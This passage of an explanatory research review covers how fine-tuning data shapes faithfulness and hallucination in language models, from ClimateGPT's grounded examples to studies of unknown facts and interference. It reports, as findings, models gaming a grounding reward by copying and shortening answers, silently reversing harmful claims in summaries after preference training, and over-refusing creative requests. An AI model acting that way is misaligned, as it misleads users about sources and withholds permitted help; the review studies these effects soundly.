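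A program later downloaded the web pages, split them into passages and picked the best match for each answer. It compared passages with both the question and the answer, and favoured those that shared numbers with the answer. It also added as many as four *distractors*, passages that resembled the question but not the answer, so that the model would learn to ignore irrelevant search results.

Annotators could draw on a whole page, several pages or their own memory, but the model received only one passage meant to support the answer. As with XSum, the dataset left out information that the annotators had. The developers trained the model to cite its passages, but noticed early on that it sometimes invented citations. They blamed passages that did not cover everything in the answers, and removed the citations from the training data.

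### How much of the training answers the passages supported

Thulke and colleagues later audited these examples. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims and judged whether the supplied text directly supported each one:

| Author and type of example | Examples | Claims per answer | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with a senior expert | 74 | 8.6 | 93% |
| Climate scientists | 403 | 13.1 | 52% |
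| Non-experts, open-ended questions | 2,368 | 19.0 | 43% |
| Non-experts, closed-ended tasks | 1,024 | 9.6 | 91% |

The scientists' figure was low largely because they had supplied passages only for the most important claims in their answers. The non-experts' open-ended answers averaged 19 claims, far more than one short passage is likely to support.

The prompt for a closed-ended task, such as summarizing a text, already contains the text. The 91% must refer to support from that text, because the passages attached to these examples were all distractors.

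### Retraining without the grounded examples

Thulke and colleagues then repeated the instruction fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter ClimateGPT with different parts of the non-expert data removed. They tested each version on 334 open-ended prompts that they had kept out of training, with passages from the usual search:

| Non-expert examples removed | Claims per answer | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
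| None (the original model) | 21.1 | 30% |
| Grounded | 19.2 | 57% |
| Grounded and closed-ended | 18.9 | 49% |
| Grounded and open-ended | 20.1 | 58% |
| All | 20.4 | 53% |

Removing the grounded examples nearly doubled the share of supported claims. The answers became only slightly shorter, and the number of supported claims in each rose from about 6 to about 11, so the model did not improve just by saying less.

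The closed-ended tasks seem to have helped, since removing them as well lowered support from 57% to 49%. They show the model how to work from a supplied text, even though the text is part of the user's request and not a search result. Removing the ungrounded open-ended examples made almost no difference. Thulke and colleagues kept these examples in the training data for the final model, ClimateGPT Faithful+, because they expected other benefits.

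The original model made little use of its passages. They supported 30% of its claims when it saw them and 25% when it didn't. A 70-billion-parameter version also scored 30%, so a larger model did not solve the problem. Llama 2 Chat, which has the same base model as the small ClimateGPT but different fine-tuning, scored 48%, which suggests that ClimateGPT's later training caused the problem, not its base model. Newer general-purpose models scored higher than Faithful+, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (67%) and GPT-4o (72%).

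One test question asks about the purpose of the Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. The original model wrote that the review was scheduled to begin in 2023, which the passages did not mention. Faithful+ kept closer to the passages and described the review's purpose as set out in Article 14 of the agreement. Thulke and colleagues acknowledge that some users might have found the year helpful.

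The improvement also appeared on 1,013 questions about climate policy documents, where support rose from 44% to 58%. LettuceDetect, a separate program that marks unsupported words, gave a similar result on the original test, where the share of answers with no marked words rose from 6% to 34%.

### Was divergence the cause?

The removed examples included the 1,024 closed-ended tasks, whose answers were well supported by the text in the prompt. But every passage attached to them was a distractor, so the right response was always to ignore the search results. A model trained on these examples might learn to ignore search results in general, even if no answer contained an unsupported claim. Thulke and colleagues removed the open-ended and closed-ended grounded examples together, so their experiment doesn't show which group caused the harm.

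The support rates weakly suggest that divergence was not the whole cause. An ideally trained model should match the rate of supported content in its training answers. The scientists' and senior expert's grounded examples, which remained in the data for Faithful+, averaged about 58% support, and Faithful+ reached 57%. The original model's data also included the non-experts' open-ended examples, which lowered the average to about 46%, but that model reached only 30%. The distractors could explain this shortfall. However, the close match for Faithful+ may be a coincidence, because people chose the scientists' passages while a search program chose the test passages.

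The counts in the two papers suggest that the grounded examples repeated answers that were also in the data without passages. If so, Faithful+ still trained on the same answers, only without the poorly matched passages. That would further strengthen the case that the problem was how answers were paired with passages.

The grounded non-expert examples made up about 4% of the data, but probably had more influence than that share suggests. In the original training, the developers repeated the climate examples many times, so non-expert examples accounted for 54% of all training samples. There was no comparison with a model trained after removing the same number of random examples, a control that proved important in studies of filtering for summarization.

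The automatic judge is another weakness. Thulke and colleagues compared it with experts' labels for 1,367 answers by other models. It matched 93.7% of the "faithful" labels but only 29.5% of the "not faithful" ones, and 86.7% of all labels. These figures imply that the experts labelled about 89% of the answers "faithful", so labelling every answer "faithful" would have matched the experts slightly more often than the judge did. The experts' labels were also noisy, and when Thulke and colleagues checked some of the disagreements, they agreed with the judge more often than with the experts.

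On another dataset, the judge was too strict, accepting only 20.6% of the claims that people considered supported. For example, it rejected a claim that global warming threatens polar bears with extinction because the evidence mentioned threatened Arctic species but did not name polar bears. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the comparison between models is better evidence because the same judge scored both and LettuceDetect also favoured Faithful+.

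### When the model already knows the answer

Training on answers that the documents fully support can also teach a model to disregard documents. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters on three instruction datasets. At intervals during training, they tested the models with documents that contradicted well-known facts, such as a passage suggesting that the capital of France was Lyon. They measured *context reliance*, the share of answers that followed the document instead of the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in earlier training).

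In one case, Llama 2's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in fine-tuning, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension, kept improving long after the fall began. The same rise and fall appeared with all three models and all three datasets, even when the prompt included an instruction to prioritize the document.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues tried several changes to the training data to find the cause:

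- They removed the 5% of Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, that mentioned countries or capitals. Context reliance still fell on questions about capitals.
- They kept only the 30% or so of Alpaca's examples that came with a text or other input. It still fell.
- They trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer appears word for word in the passage. It still fell.
- They removed the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage. Context reliance hardly fell on Alpaca, and did not fall on SQuAD.

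The SQuAD result shows that this effect is separate from divergence, because none of the answers go beyond their passages. The effect comes from examples that the model can answer without reading the supplied text. For example, the model can probably name the country Lionel Messi plays for without an overview of his career, but it needs a table of scores to list the top five players in it.

To explain why reliance first rises and then falls, Goyal, Baek and colleagues analyse a very small model with three input tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". "Bangkok" is the context, and "Thailand" is the subject. Leaving out a smaller term for "capital", the model scores each possible answer as

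score = attention to context × support from context + attention to subject × support from memory

If the model doesn't know the fact, only the context helps. If it knows the fact, its memory also favours the right answer, and initially does so more strongly than the context. Training can therefore reduce the loss on known facts by moving attention from the context to the subject.

At first, the examples that need the context have the highest loss and pull attention towards it. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 0.1 on these examples and 0.7 on known facts. The strength with which an example changes the model is roughly proportional to one minus this probability, which gives 0.9 and 0.3. Later, when the probabilities have reached 0.99 and 0.9, the strengths are 0.01 and 0.1. The known facts now dominate, and pull attention back towards memory. (The numbers are invented for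 illustration, and the analysis covers a much simpler model than the ones in the experiments.)

A faithfulness filter would keep examples with redundant documents, because the documents support the answers. Yet these examples teach a model that it can often do without the document. Divergent answers teach it to add information that the document lacks. A single example can do both if an annotator adds a well-known fact that is missing from the passage, because the model can predict that fact only from memory.

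Relying less on a document is not always a fault. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families. The tuned models were less likely to accept a false statement in the prompt, but only when it was a brief contradiction with no supporting evidence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes the opposite risk. Fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more supporting text made them more accurate when the prompt's text was right, but generally less accurate when it was wrong or missing.

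### When the training examples have no documents

Much instruction data consists of open questions and creative requests with no document attached. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, tested how such data affects a model already trained to work from documents. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on question answering and summarization, then trained it further on ordinary instruction data after removing the examples that came with a text.

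The model's score for following open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But its faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, although the prompts included an instruction not to add new information. Longer outputs were only part of the reason, since faithfulness also fell substantially on outputs no longer than the reference answer.

The additional examples had no source for their answers to go beyond, so divergence can't explain this drop. The model probably got used to answering from memory, or lost some of what it had learned about using documents. Examples without sources aren't always harmful, however. Removing 8,503 open-ended examples without passages from ClimateGPT's training data hardly changed faithfulness, though many other general instructions remained.

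Fine-tuning on tasks with documents can also make a model worse at following instructions. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on such tasks, its instruction-following score fell from 0.79 to 0.49. Training on a mix of these tasks and instruction data avoided most of the loss, with scores of 0.75 for following instructions and 0.80 for faithfulness.

They improved on the mixture by having the model produce several answers to each prompt, scoring them automatically and training on the best. With 2,000 selected answers, faithfulness reached 0.92 and instruction following was 0.77. On CNN/DM, where the human references often add information, faithfulness rose from 0.67 to 0.88. Replacing divergent references with better-supported answers may account for some of that gain. But they used the same automatic measure to select the training answers and to score the results,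 and it may give higher scores to copied text.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) also attributes the problem to training examples whose answers barely depend on the user's text. It reports that examples whose answers do depend on that text are rare in three common instruction datasets. Its remedy is to mark those examples with a kind of control code. Adding the code to a later prompt makes the model attend more to the text the user supplies.

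### When later training changes what a document says

After instruction fine-tuning, developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that this *preference training* can cause a different kind of unfaithfulness. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which was true or acceptable in one version and false or offensive in the other, and asked models to summarize them. A summary could include a separate warning about the claim, but it had to report the claim correctly.

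The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, summarized the first kind of document faithfully more often than the second kind. The gap was 4.2 percentage points after instruction fine-tuning and 31.2 points after preference training. On documents with harmful or socially sensitive claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

These models changed information in the document, whereas a model that has learned from divergent references adds information the document doesn't contain. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training penalizes faithful summaries of harmful claims. Safety examples in the instruction data may also contribute. The gap for a smaller Tulu 3 model was 6.3 points in the standard version and 3.8 points when it was fine-tuned without those examples.

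### Rewriting examples and rewarding support

Developers can rewrite grounded examples so that a model has to rely on the passage. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 examples by replacing names in existing question-answering data so that the passage contradicts what a model has likely memorized. This method targets reliance on memorized facts more than source-reference divergence. Goyal, Baek and colleagues had found that training on such altered facts helped only on tasks similar to the added examples and did not fix other conflicts, such as a request to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

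In *RAC*, Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026) worked with data closer to ClimateGPT's. Their model reads search results and asks the user a question to clarify an ambiguous request. The existing datasets had no passages, so the researchers found some afterwards by searching with each human-written question. The fine-tuned model still tended to add details that were not in its passages.

To reduce this, they created unfaithful questions by randomly switching, word by word, between a model that saw the passages and one that did not. They then trained the first model to prefer the faithful versions. On one dataset, its AlignScore, an automatic measure of support, rose from 79.1 to 81.7 out of 100. The gain is modest, perhaps partly because the human questions used as good examples were not written from the passages either.

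Reinforcement learning replaces written answers with a reward for sentences that the passages support. When Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B this way in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. When they added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

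Their alternative rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds information that isn't in the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model produced for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, this typically cut the error rate of sentences in the models' own words by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

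## What if the answers in instruction data go beyond what the model knows?

Training a model on answers that contain facts it doesn't know probably teaches it to guess. In the most direct test, a model trained on answers with only familiar facts scored 69.9 out of 100 for the accuracy of its biographies, while one trained on answers with only unfamiliar facts scored 38.4. Much of that gap comes from refusals, which the score counts as correct. Training on new facts can also make a model lose facts it already knew, and researchers disagree about whether guessing explains this loss too.

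### Knowledge in place of a source

When a user asks for a brief history of coffee and supplies no document, the model has only its parametric knowledge, so this knowledge takes the place of the source. A training answer that states a fact outside that knowledge is a divergent reference, even if the fact is true.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, define this formally. They split the answer R to a prompt P into a set of single claims, C(R | P), and leave out any claim that the prompt already supplies. If K is the set of claims that the model knows before fine-tuning, a training example is *knowledge-aligned* when

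C(R | P) ⊆ K

which means that the model already knows every claim in the answer. They include unstated knowledge as well. To write a haiku, for example, a model has to know how many lines and syllables it needs.

The analogy between a model's knowledge and a source article is imperfect. A model may recall a date when asked one way and miss it when asked another, while an article either contains the date or doesn't. Researchers can't read a model's knowledge directly, so they have to infer it from test questions. The same answer can also be divergent for one model and not for another. Finally, fine-tuning can add to a model's knowledge or damage it, while an article stays the same throughout training.

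### What happens as a model learns new facts

To measure knowledge by degrees, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times. They used ten prompts with different example questions, and for each prompt took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. This gave four categories:

- **HighlyKnown:** the most likely answer is always right.
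- **MaybeKnown:** the most likely answer is sometimes right.
- **WeaklyKnown:** the most likely answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is.
- **Unknown:** no answer is right.

The questions covered simple facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and 36% of them were Unknown. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

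The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the point of best validation accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did clear harm. (Models trained on XSum likewise learned unsupported words late.)

A simple formula fits the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

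accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole dataset. If half the data is Unknown, the formula predicts that learning that half lowers accuracy by about four points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between the two stopping points.

The harm also spread to seven kinds of fact that the training data did not cover. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for instance, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

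One of their results fits that explanation less well. When all the training facts were Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. Learning to guess when it lacks the answer would not, by itself, make a model fail on questions it had always answered correctly.

Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably can work better than training only on facts it recalls perfectly. Accuracy at early stopping was 43.6% with MaybeKnown facts and 40.5% with HighlyKnown facts, because training on MaybeKnown facts made the model better at recalling other facts that it had recalled unreliably.

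### What a model does when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain guessing as the best a model can do during training. If it can't work out the right answer to each unfamiliar question, it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. They call the result a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers P that minimizes

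Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for each one, and L is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, P is simply the overall distribution of answers in those examples. The even spread over 120 months in the worked example of medical summaries was a blind guess of this kind. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will fall back on P whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

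They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second version, only the answers to familiar questions were spread this way, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

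A second experiment used short trivia questions and changed some training answers to "I don't know". Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions taught the model to say "I don't know" mainly when a test question was unfamiliar. When the same number of answers were changed at random, the model said it whether or not the question was familiar. The effect therefore depends on which questions have that answer, not just on how many.

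Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The model earned 2 points for a correct letter and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters scored ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed if the penalty for declining to answer was also 3 points, and declined if there was no penalty.

These experiments strongly support the account when a model knows nothing about the question. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet explain how models behave on partly familiar questions, which are common in practice.

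### Training on the model's own answers

If unfamiliar facts do harm, more accurate training answers could produce a less accurate model. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this effect with biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write about 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents, and trained the same model on each set separately. They then tested both resulting models on 183 other people with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and measures the share that a reference collection supports.

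The base model wrote much more accurate biographies with documents than from memory, scoring 55.4 against 39.1 in the test. But after fine-tuning on the document-aided biographies, it scored 35.7, slightly below the 37.9 it scored after fine-tuning on those from memory. Preference training produced a much larger gap. The score fell to 23.5 when the document-aided biographies were preferred over those from memory, and rose to 41.6 when both biographies came from memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

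Lin and colleagues built a method on this finding. For prompts that call for facts, they replace the human answers in the training data with answers sampled from the base model. For other prompts, such as a request for a story, they keep the human answers. These are the results for Llama 2 70B on biographies:

| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
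| Base model with five example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned with FLAME | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

FLAME recovered about half of the accuracy lost by fine-tuning on human answers, and the model followed instructions about as well. Length may explain part of the pattern, because the least accurate model also stated the most facts. A longer biography has to include more obscure details, which a model is more likely to get wrong.

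The method also assumes that a base model writes only what it knows, but nearly half of the facts in the biographies it wrote were wrong. Training the model on its answers can therefore teach it to repeat false claims it made up.

### Removing what the model can't recall

Becker and colleagues remove unfamiliar claims one at a time instead of replacing whole answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, tests whether the base model can recall each claim:

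1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits a human answer into claims and picks out those that require knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers every question twice.
3. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produced an answer that implies it and no more than two produced one that contradicts it.
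5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

They applied this method to 3,467 English prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers, with Qwen3-4B as the base model. The method classified 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge as known and turned 302 answers into refusals.

One training answer said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the claim. The claim was true, but the model would have had to learn it from that answer.

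The test also makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, although nine of the ten answers gave that year. Every question also asked for the city, and three got a wrong city in response. Almost a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answer, so the model may have known some of them.

Becker and colleagues then compared models trained on different versions of the data. Here UNIT is an earlier method that removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability, and Evidence Rewrite keeps only those of the model's own claims that Wikipedia supports. Each model wrote 500 biographies:

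| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims in the other biographies | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason is that this base model is much smaller than Llama 2 70B, so its own answers contain more errors. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers but checks them, and its better result supports this explanation.

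Refusals raised Recall Rewrite's score to 76.4, because this version of FActScore counts a refusal as 100% correct. The model refused to write about half of the people. Without the refusals, its average is about 52, still well above the 34 for ordinary fine-tuning. But leaving out the hardest people would raise any model's average, and the model also produced only half as many supported claims in total.

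Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage comes from the refusals in its training data, which teach the model when to decline. When the researchers kept only 100 of the 302 refusals, FActScore fell to 49.7 and the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's.

### Changing only the share of known claims

To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same 1,777 answered prompts and the same 302 refusals. They changed only which knowledge-dependent claims the answers kept:

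| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals in 500 biographies | Supported claims in the other biographies | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

Without the refusals, the three scores come to about 47, 37 and 38. Removing unknown claims still helped, but by about ten points instead of more than thirty.

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 times and another only 4, as the blind-guess account predicts. Removing every unknown claim from the training answers leaves refusal as the usual response to a question beyond the model's knowledge, whereas keeping those claims makes a confident answer the usual response.

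Raising the share of known claims from 0% to 50% brought no gain, which doesn't match the linear harm found in the earlier study of PaLM 2. One possible reason is that half the claims in a typical answer were still unknown in the 50% version, so nearly every factual answer still went beyond what the model knew. If so, the harm depends on whether an answer contains any unknown claims rather than how many. The test covers only one model and one dataset, and the answers in the 0% version were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5 in the 100% version.

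A more cautious model can also refuse requests it should answer. On questions about invented concepts, the main Recall Rewrite model refused 66.3% of those it should have refused, compared with 43.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. But more of its refusals were mistaken, and it declined 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, most of them creative writing tasks.

### Do new facts damage old ones?

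Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which is that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained only known facts.

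To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which real country each one was in. Some places had city-like names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million facts about places with city-like names, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points.

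The researchers argue that a general habit of guessing should do similar harm in both cases, since both contain the same number of unknown facts. A shortage of storage space should too. They also made names that fell in between, by replacing parts of the city-like names with random text, and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities inside the model before training | Loss of accuracy on real places |
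|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector k, its internal representation, and each country y has an output vector u_y. When the model learns that a new place is in country a, the score of country y for an old place changes by

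η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two places are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises Greece's score for Milan, and if this happens often enough, Greece's score overtakes Italy's. A random identifier overlaps less with Milan, so it does less damage. The formula is an idealization that predicts which names do more harm, but not how much.

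Their remedy, *self-distillation*, keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. They train for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy of the model, and continue training on all the facts with

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's)

With λ = 1, the loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected known facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. On ordinary instruction data from Alpaca, self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from 7.4 points to 1.7. That test had only 229 questions, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

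### Guessing or interference?

The two accounts mostly explain different errors. Interference can explain why a model says Milan is in Greece, but it explains little about an invented biography of someone the model never knew about. Learned guessing explains the biography, and also why the known-share test changed refusals so much. It is also the closer counterpart of source-reference divergence, because training a summarization model can't alter the article it summarizes.

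The fictional-city experiment doesn't rule out that the model learns to guess even about facts it knows. A random identifier is easy to recognize, so a model could learn to guess only when it sees one. Bergadena looks much more like the name of a real city, and a model that learns to guess about such names might start guessing about real cities too. Under both accounts, then, names that look more like real ones would do more harm.

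Other evidence suggests that the model may still store the old facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. When all the training facts of one type were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and the model attended less to the person's name in the question. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy and attention. They also found that a few new facts did severe harm if the data contained no known facts of the same type, which the number of overlapping new facts alone can't easily explain.

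*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) cites an earlier study that similarly found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can lead a model to give generic answers even when it has stored the right one. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may disrupt recall without erasing the fact.

Looking at the wrong answers could separate the accounts. Suppose a model learned that a few invented cities with names similar to Milan are in Greece, and that many places with very different names are in Peru. Its errors about Milan should favour Greece if similar facts interfere with each other, but Peru if the model is guessing from the overall distribution of unfamiliar answers.

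Another test would teach the model to answer "I don't know" about Bergadena. Under the guessing account, this should not affect its answers about Milan, but under interference it could make the model decline questions about Milan too. Gekhman and colleagues ran a related experiment in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to all Unknown training questions. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 passes, without the usual decline. But at early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the ordinary model. It probably declined some questions it could have answered. Interference could cause this, but so could an inaccurate estimate of what the model knows.

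Self-distillation could provide a third test, because Kaplan and colleagues measured its effect only on facts the model already had some knowledge of. If a model trained this way still answered that Milan is in Italy but also made up biographies of people absent from its training data, guessing and interference would be separate problems that need separate remedies.
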